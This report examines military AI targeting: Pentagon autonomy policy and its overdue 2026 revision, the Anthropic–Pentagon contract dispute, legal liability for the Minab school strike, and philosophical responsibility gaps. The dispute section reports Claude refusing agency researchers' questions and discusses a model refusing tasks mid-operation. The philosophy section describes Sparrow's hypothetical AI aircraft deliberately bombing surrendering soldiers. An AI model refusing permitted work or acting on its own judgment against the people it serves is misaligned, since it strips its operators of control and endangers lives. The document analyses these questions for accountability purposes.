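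The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which presumably leaves out Maven because a person orders each strike. A Tomahawk fired at a building that people have approved as a target isn't an autonomous weapon either, so AI can help at nearly every step before the launch without triggering the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Senior officials could not realistically review every update to a program that also handles supply data, but the Pentagon could get much of the benefit by applying the directive's rules on testing and operator training to targeting software without requiring the senior review.

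### The overdue 2026 revision

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The strategy did not repeal the directive, but it favours speed, while the directive requires developers to stop for tests and approvals.

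President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify whether the updated directive should keep the "appropriate levels" standard or the senior review.

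Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that enemies might provoke such accidents to get host countries to restrict or expel US forces. He also asked how the new directive would protect American troops from wrong targeting recommendations by decision-support systems, which the current directive doesn't appear to cover.

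The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision. Oliverio (2026) still cited the 2023 version on 16 September in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Pentagon could have finished an update without releasing it, since the law requires it to notify Congress, but not the public, of changes.

Pentagon projects do not always follow the existing guidelines closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were in early stages.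 But the office that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Voluntary promises and the EU AI Act

| Instrument | Who has accepted it | Does it cover military decision support? | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | More than 170 states, as binding law | Yes, when people use the software to plan or decide on attacks | Verify targets, and cancel or suspend mistaken attacks |
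| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US Department of Defense, as internal policy | Apparently not, if the software is not part of a weapon | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, voluntarily | Yes | Understand the system's limits and guard against automation bias |
| US-China statement (2024) | The two presidents, voluntarily | No | Keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
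| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | The EU, as binding law | No | Oversee high-risk civilian systems and be able to override them |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and asks states to train the people who use or approve them. This makes it the most relevant of these texts to what reportedly went wrong at Minab. However, it has no means of enforcement, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

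The first version also asked states to keep humans involved in every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the final text in November 2023. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Their statement is narrower than the passage the United States had dropped, because it does not mention the information a leader would use to decide. The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 began in the warning systems, and a president who personally made a decision based on a false warning would still meet the statement's standard for human control. Biden's administration had also forbidden US agencies to remove people from the steps that inform a president's nuclear decisions, in guidance issued under a 2024 national security memorandum. Trump's June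 memorandum rescinds both the 2024 memorandum and that guidance. Congress has separately declared a policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much more specific about override. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border forces.

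The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It may therefore require an override function in an employer's recruitment software, but it does not require one in military software that ranks bombing targets.

### What states agreed at the UN

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Prompt Media reports that the convention's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for a possible new instrument but leaves the instrument's legal form open.

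The group had argued for years about how to describe the human role. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch, while "control" suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards.

An opinion article republished by Formosa Deportiva accuses American and Russian lawyers of weakening a provision that would have required people to review AI-generated targets before a strike. It also blames them for limiting the report to war, which leaves out a government's use of such weapons against protesters. The article is hostile to both governments and doesn't quote the wording before and after the change, so it is weak evidence of how much the provision changed. If the account is right, the change is important because the provision would have covered decision-support systems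 such as Lavender and Maven as well as autonomous weapons.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. According to a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting, more than 100 states wanted a new treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or could accept a binding protocol. Russia drew out the talks to obstruct tougher limits, and the United States opposed binding rules.

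The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and a month earlier 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

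The Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting all others. Campaigners argue that states should act before armies depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a one-year mandate and blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress.

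The United States and Russia have argued in these talks that the existing law of war is sufficient. That law applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, but a treaty could settle important points it leaves open, such as whether the duty to cancel an attack requires a working radio link.

China has supported a ban in principle but defined the weapons it would cover very narrowly. In its papers for the talks, a weapon qualifies only if, among other criteria, it cannot be stopped once activated. A state could escape such a ban by adding a stop control, even if no operator would have time to use it.

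A binding treaty would have weaknesses too. The states most likely to field these weapons could refuse to join, and inspectors might struggle to tell a supervised drone from an autonomous one if the only difference was a software setting. A ban on weapons that target people would also miss some dangerous cases. It might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, because the drone's software was probably searching for propane tanks.

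### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier could set its own limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

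Anthropic argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon held that private companies should not constrain military action, and the Justice Department added that the restrictions could disable military systems during operations (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). The government said it acted because Anthropic rejected the contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

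Two courts reached different results under different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the blacklisting and noted that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled the blacklisting "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

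The government relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, because it held that the statute before it did not require one, but the dissenting judge thought the statute did.

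The Pentagon has good reason to worry that a model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The refusal would be an override that no commander had ordered, possibly by a system that knew little about the situation. This concern justifies testing for refusals or choosing another supplier, but it does not address Anthropic's claim about reliability. Answering that claim would require error rates from realistic trials.

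Contract terms are a weak way to secure human control. They bind only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from another that accepts "any lawful use". That phrase permits some uses of autonomous weapons, because the law of war does not require a person to approve each attack. The June memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

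The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

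## Who is legally responsible when an AI-assisted attack is a mistake?

After a mistaken attack, victims can make a claim against the state, prosecutors can charge the people who approved the attack or their commanders, and families can sue the company that supplied the software. For the attack on the school in Minab, the claim against the United States is strong but hard to enforce. A prosecution would depend on what particular people knew, and a lawsuit against the company would face several defences.

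### The state

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which binds the United States, makes each side responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A state is also responsible for the acts of its other government bodies, such as intelligence agencies. At Minab, one analyst reportedly noticed the school and others approved the strike, but all of them worked for the same state.

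Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, because a commander still authorises the weapon's use. If armed forces ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation, Pacholska suggests treating them as agents of the state.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law. In Pacholska's example, an automated defence system at a military base detects a group with weapons approaching in the dark. The group ignores warnings, sentries confirm that it looks hostile, and the commander authorises fire. The people turn out to be villagers who fled an attack and brought machetes for protection. Some argue that the state has broken the rule against attacking civilians, whatever the commander believed. Others argue that "directing" an attack at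 civilians implies intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation.

Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in case law, including a 2005 decision on claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. But few legal opinions treat mistake as a general excuse for states, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*. The dispute matters less in the Minab case, because neither view excuses an unreasonable mistake. If staff could feasibly have checked the building and did not, the United States broke the law, even though the staff sincerely believed the building was a naval facility.

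Human Rights Watch points out that a state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. But reparation is hard to get. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from a treaty that Iran had used to sue it. The court also ruled in 2012 that states are immune in each other's national courts for what their forces do in armed conflict, even for serious violations. Iranian courts have ordered the United States to pay billions of dollars in other cases, but such judgments are very hard to collect.

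American courts offer little recourse either. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, because US law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's separate case at the International Court of Justice, paying $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians on board, or about $250,000 each, without admitting liability. Pacholska notes that states also make such payments for obvious violations, so a payment does not show that an attack was lawful.

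### The people who approved the strike

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an unlawful attack. War crimes under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), include "intentionally directing attacks" against buildings used for education, as quoted in the Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026). The statute's general rule on state of mind, reproduced in slides from HSE University (2020), requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

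The crime requires knowledge, and an officer who honestly mistakes a school for a naval base does not know that the target is a school. The mistake need not be reasonable, so carelessness is usually not enough to convict. Perversely, an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds may be safer from prosecution than one who reads the file, notices a playground and approves the strike anyway. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer suspected the truth.

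Recklessness, a lower standard, means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that it can be enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully". The US military generally reads that word to mean "deliberately". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that even gross negligence would not satisfy the Rome Statute. The Yugoslavia tribunal worked under a different statute, so its rulings do not settle what the Rome Statute requires.

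The choice of standard matters particularly for AI, because an officer may know a system's error rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. If an officer approves 50 names from a list that is wrong 10% of the time, the officer can be over 99% sure that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But a prosecutor must usually prove what the officer knew about a particular attack, and the risk for each name was only 10%. Recklessness fits much better than knowledge here, because accepting a 10% risk of killing the wrong person without reading the available evidence could be unjustified for every name.

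Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that the ICC currently has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither country has joined the court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction without joining, but this would expose its officials to prosecution for killing protesters.

Rona thinks prosecution may be possible under the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Rona thinks a school could qualify. This argument is ingenious but doubtful, because the list leaves out schools and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. If Rona is right, a future administration could still prosecute, because there is no time limit for war crimes that cause death.

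Just Security considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, but negligence is enough. An officer whose job was to confirm that target data was current could therefore be guilty without suspecting that the building was a school. The charge applies only to people subject to military law, which generally excludes civilian analysts and political leaders. Someone must also have had the duty, and at Minab nobody seems to have been clearly assigned to check the age of the intelligence.

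The crew who launched the missiles are the least likely defendants. Rona says they would be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful. An order to fire at coordinates labelled as a naval facility would have looked ordinary.

### Commanders, and whether a machine can be a subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, must have known or should have known about the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. Just Security describes a stricter test that the Statute applies to civilian superiors, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That test would probably apply to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unless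 a court found that he was effectively acting as a military commander.

A commander can be convicted under the "should have known" standard only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The standard is close to negligence, so commanders may seem easier to convict than the officers below them. But if everyone who approved the Minab strike honestly believed the target was military, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, however badly the headquarters was run.

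It is more sensible to treat the AI system as a weapon or tool, and judge the commander's own decision to use it, than to treat it as the commander's subordinate. A commander who had seen test results showing that the system often mistook schools for barracks, and used it without further checks, could be directly responsible. If the system were treated as a subordinate, a commander who should have known that it would attack civilians could be guilty even if no person had intended the attack. The analogy is poor because a machine has no intent, so it can't commit the underlying crime, and a commander can't deter it by threatening punishment. This approach would also convict commanders of war crimes for negligence, which the rules on direct responsibility generally avoid.

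Rona thinks the people who made the policies behind the strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. Hegseth had dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" and cut the staff who check for civilians. A prosecutor would still need to connect those decisions to the deaths. Hegseth's remarks may reveal his attitude to legal limits, but they are not evidence that he knew the target list was unreliable.

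### Three legal readings of Minab

The most serious conclusion came from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, in a report dated 14 September 2026. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply. The mission considered the failure worse than negligence and wrote that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acting recklessly", according to *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynetnews, 2026).

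"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The published wording also attributes awareness to the United States as a whole. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware, and the analyst who noticed the changes apparently did not approve the strike. The label "indiscriminate" is also open to dispute because, as Rona notes, lawyers normally use it for attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, whereas this missile struck the building it was aimed at. The mission's finding of recklessness would answer that objection if the evidence supports it.

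According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the account of an outdated database label, although both could be true. If such intelligence existed, someone had recently considered this building, which makes the failure to get a current picture harder to excuse. But a commander might have left at any moment, so those responsible may also have had less time to check.

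The US government rejects the finding. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response addressed what the reviewers had checked.

A second reading, which Just Security holds, is that the strike was unlawful but probably not a war crime. In April, more than 100 US-based experts took a similar view, saying that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, goes further in its *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), arguing that the failure to verify was so obvious that it would be difficult to deny intent or conscious acceptance of the risk.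 A gross failure can be evidence of what someone knew, but it is weak evidence if each reviewer assumed that somebody else had checked.

The third reading is that the strike was an excusable error. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. Lack of intent is a good defence to the gravest charges, but it does not make the attack lawful. The better argument for this reading is that staff relied in good faith on an official database while quickly preparing a huge operation. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, poor military judgment is not by itself a violation.

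In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, points out a problem with this defence. The strike came on the first day of the war, after a long military build-up that gave planners every opportunity to be careful. Boothby also thinks Iran clearly breached its own duty by having a school so close to a military compound. That may be right, but Iran's breach would not release the United States from the duty to verify.

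The public evidence best supports the interpretation that the United States failed to take the precautions the law requires. Journalists found the school in public sources, the building could not move, and the United States chose when to start the war. The Pentagon's unpublished report may contain facts that would change this assessment.

| If the evidence shows that | It would support |
|---|---|
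| Someone who approved the strike had seen that the building was a school | A war crime under any of the standards |
| Someone saw a warning about this site and approved the strike without checking | A war crime if recklessness is enough, and otherwise dereliction of duty |
| Commanders knew that much of the target list was outdated but kept to the schedule | Recklessness by the commanders |
| Nobody who approved the strike suspected an error, but they had time for a simple check | An unlawful failure of precaution |
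| Staff examined recent images and public sources, and the building still appeared to be military | An excusable error |

Just Security reports that three missiles struck the school in succession and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils. Anyone who saw signs of civilians after the first missile and could have stopped the others had a duty to stop them.

### The software company

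In American law, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker over a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a failure to warn. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Under the European Union's revised product liability directive, software sold after 9 December 2026 does count as one.

A suit over Maven would probably claim that the software should have flagged such an old record, or that Palantir should have warned users that it would not. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. It has a good case on the data, since a government agency kept the database. Its case on deficiencies depends on what the contract required and what the company told users. If Palantir knew that analysts expected Maven to catch old intelligence and did not correct them, the failure-to-warn claim would be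 much stronger.

Bo argues that systems like Maven already include functions to flag the age of data, and that failing to configure them properly would be a failure of precaution. If Maven had such a function before the strike and Central Command left it off, most of the blame would fall on the military. Palantir later added a check on the intelligence behind a target, but this would not help the families much, because American courts generally do not accept an improvement made after an accident as proof that the earlier product was defective.

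Palantir could also use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). After a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The defence applies less clearly to Maven than to a helicopter hatch, because Palantir updates the software often and the Pentagon may not have approved precise specifications for every function.

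Even without that defence, the families would have difficulty suing over a wartime attack. In the Flight 655 case, the appeals court dismissed the claims against the companies that built Aegis as well as those against the government.

The families would also have to prove that the defect caused the deaths. Many things reportedly went wrong at Minab, and Palantir could argue that officials who bypassed other warnings would have bypassed one from Maven too. Suppose a warning would have stopped 40% of strikes like this one. No family could then show that a warning would more likely than not have stopped the strike that killed their relatives. Palantir could therefore win every case even though its design had contributed to many of the deaths. Most of the evidence needed to estimate the real percentage is in classified Pentagon files.

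### Proposals for reform

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for civilian harm even if no one proved that a person was at fault. In 2016 Crootof applied the idea to serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. A 2022 version covers any act of war that injures civilians, including lawful ones. It would therefore avoid the dispute over reasonable mistakes, and Pacholska's villagers would receive compensation without a court condemning the commander.

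A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. At the Flight 655 rate, compensation for Minab would be about $39 million, a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. But that is far more than the cost of a few days of analysts' time to check the whole target list, so the liability could still encourage better checks. A more serious difficulty is that the states most likely to owe money would have to agree to the system.

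Governments would more easily accept a fund that compensates victims without deciding whether an attack was lawful. The United States already makes voluntary payments, and in 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them. A full year's money would come to about $19,000 for each of the 157 people that the UN mission counted as killed at Minab. The fund would need more money than that, and it would have to give victims a right to claim, since officials now decide whether to pay at all. Families might also see payment without a finding of responsibility as a way to buy their silence, so accepting payment should not prevent an investigation.

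Criminal law could also cover recklessness more clearly. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, proposes this alongside reforms to the systems that produce repeated errors. After an American aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime. Under a clearer recklessness rule, officers who fear prison may reject too many valid targets. An officer who never looks at the evidence would also remain hard to convict, because recklessness still requires awareness of the risk. A duty to open the evidence before approving a target, with discipline for those who skip it, would address that failure more directly.

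Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must verify both their targets and the reliability of their AI systems. A commander preparing an attack can't test a large software system alone, so they can verify its reliability only if the people who buy the software supply realistic test results.

Mandatory logs would make all these routes easier to use. Bo suggests recording decisions in a form that nobody can alter. A useful log would show each reviewer's actions, which version of the software produced a recommendation, and how old its data was. It could not show what a reviewer was thinking, and officers might avoid recording doubts that a prosecutor could later use against them.

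The government would also control the logs and could classify them. Judges could respond by assuming that the missing records would have hurt the side that withheld them. This would be reasonable in a claim for compensation against the state, since the state chose to withhold the records, but unfair in the trial of an officer who has no power to release them.

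## Can a machine's error leave no one morally to blame?

An officer who carelessly approves a strike on a school has done wrong, whether or not a court could convict them. Some philosophers think an AI's error could leave no one to blame, even morally, because the people involved may neither control nor foresee what the machine does. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

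The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, an article about machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. Together they give this argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines will cause harms that nobody who built or used them could control or foresee.
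3. A machine cannot itself be to blame.
4. Some of these harms will therefore leave nobody to blame.
5. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
6. An army therefore may not use weapons whose killings typically leave nobody to blame.

Matthias argues only for the first four steps. He thinks society can't do without learning machines and therefore needs new moral and legal practices to deal with the gap. Sparrow adds the last two steps and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

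In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns a building's traffic by trial and error leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since installation, and learning this way has to involve some errors. This argument doesn't cover every automated mistake. In 2003, Patriot classified a Tornado jet as a missile because of criteria that people had written and could have made narrower.

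In Sparrow's main example, which is more extreme, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the system's limits, or if the system has learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer.

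The machine in this example understands the situation and chooses to commit a crime, which is different from mistaking a bus for a launcher. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely hard to predict, the officer who orders its use remains responsible, as with artillery shells that land off target. So by his own account, someone is responsible for most errors of present systems. He does think a version of the problem arises when a pilot relies on an AI's labels to decide whether to fire. But the pilot's blame should depend on whether there was a reason to doubt the label and time to check it.

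### Is control over a risk enough?

Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders have more control than the gap argument allows. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would reliably bring it about and it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander sends a drone with no radio link to attack legitimate targets in a region. The drone might hit one truck, another truck or nothing, so the commander doesn't control which truck it hits, but does control whether people in the region face the risk of a wrong attack.

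Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer is obviously responsible, so a person can be responsible without controlling which victim dies. The comparison doesn't show that the commander and the killer are equally to blame, because the commander's intentions may be good.

Matthias had rejected this kind of answer in a footnote, arguing that statistics about a machine's performance do not guarantee against errors and so do not help to settle who is responsible. Himmelreich's view is more convincing, because people often blame one another for taking risks. A commander who orders 200 attacks by a drone that is wrong 1% of the time can expect about two wrong attacks and decide whether the operation justifies them, even without knowing which attacks they will be.

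A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue in which the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader who sent the rangers must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may have decided well. Whether a commander is also to blame depends on the evidence available and how carefully they weighed the risk.

Foresight raises a similar difficulty. Himmelreich says that commanders can foresee mistakes because no person or machine identifies targets perfectly. That is true of every weapon, so it cannot justify much blame by itself. Whether the commander knew, or should have found out, how likely mistakes were matters more. Suppose testers try a drone only in clear weather and report a 1% error rate, but it is wrong 25% of the time in use. The 200 attacks would then produce about 50 errors instead of two. If the commander had no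 reason to doubt the report, most of the blame for the difference belongs to the testers.

Vallor and Vierkant object more broadly in *Find the Gap* (2024) that people often lack full knowledge or control of what they do, yet others still reasonably hold them responsible. A soldier who forgets to unload a rifle doesn't know it is loaded when it goes off, but should have checked. The first premise is therefore too strict if it requires knowledge and control at the moment of harm. A weaker premise, that people are responsible only if they had a fair chance to learn of the danger and avoid it, is much more plausible but leaves far fewer cases in which no one is to blame.

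### Sharing blame and accepting it in advance

More than one person can be to blame for a machine's error. A developer may have hidden a weakness, a commander may have skipped a test, and a reviewer may have approved a target without reading the file. Each can be to blame for their own failure, and the reviewer's carelessness does not excuse the developer. But if 50 people each made a small, understandable mistake, the blame they deserve may seem far too little for the resulting deaths.

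Someone could also accept responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. This addresses Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish a commander for acts they did not control, because the person has agreed to take the blame for such acts, much as a guarantor agrees to repay someone else's loan.

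A guarantor who pays has done nothing wrong, however, and neither has a general who signs for a well-tested weapon that fails. The proposal makes someone answer for a death, but it cannot make that person morally guilty. It would still be useful if the general could refuse to field the weapon, because they would then have a strong reason to examine the tests. A junior officer's consent would mean little if they had to sign to keep their job.

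### Can the machine be to blame?

Sparrow thinks a machine could deserve punishment only if its suffering mattered to us as a person's does. Sending such machines to war would be as serious as sending human soldiers, which would defeat one purpose of using robots.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte challenge this in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), arguing that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the sense that a bad act reflects what the system cares about, even if punishing it would make no sense. This may reasonably describe Sparrow's aircraft, but it would not satisfy his condition for a just war. A grieving family could say that the machine acted badly, but the machine could not feel remorse or owe them an apology.

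### Does someone have to be to blame?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises his argument as two possibilities. If the harm traces back to people, they can be held responsible. If it does not, and machines are not fit to blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand that somebody be blamed.

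If the second possibility is right, Matthias is correct that some harms leave nobody to blame, and Tigard disagrees only about whether anything is then missing. Probably nothing is missing when a lift makes someone late. But for a killing in war, Sparrow can reply that the army chose to use the weapon and owes the people it kills more than it would owe the victims of a landslide.

Tigard is more persuasive about what people do when they blame someone. His *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) describes how a person harmed by a careless friend shows disappointment, which may lead the friend to apologise and take more care. Demanding an explanation is part of this practice, and people can do it before they know who was at fault. After a wrong strike, the victims' families can reasonably ask the commander, the developers and the officials who bought the system to explain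 what each of them did. Vallor and Vierkant accept much of this but think Tigard does not explain why such practices are justified. They argue that blame is justified because it teaches people to act more responsibly. On that view, there is good reason to blame a commander who ignored a test report but little reason to blame the software.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome, particularly when every option is tragic and somebody would otherwise bear the burden of choosing. This is easier to accept for a hospital dividing scarce treatment than for a planned strike, because an officer's fear of being to blame for a death is one of the things that makes them check the target.

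### Where the gap survives

A responsibility gap can remain if everyone takes proper care and a machine still does something that no reasonable test would have revealed. This resembles an ordinary accident, and Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war will be accidents. His case for banning a weapon depends on such gaps being typical of it, and they would not be typical of a weapon with a well-measured error rate.

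There may also be no full explanation for a death, even when a person is responsible for the risk. Sparrow says relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A commander can explain why it seemed worth sending the drone, but perhaps nobody can explain why it attacked a particular truck. The same is true of a stray shell, so this objection is not specific to AI, but the missing explanation is a real loss compared with a strike whose target a person chose.

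A more practical danger is that people will use the idea of a gap as an excuse. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will let AI become a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment. A commander who chose not to read the test results cannot fairly call the system's error unforeseeable.

### Tracking and tracing

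Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, a disputed standard in policy.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Their example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting system that has learned to look for the trucks usually parked beside launchers would fail in the same way.

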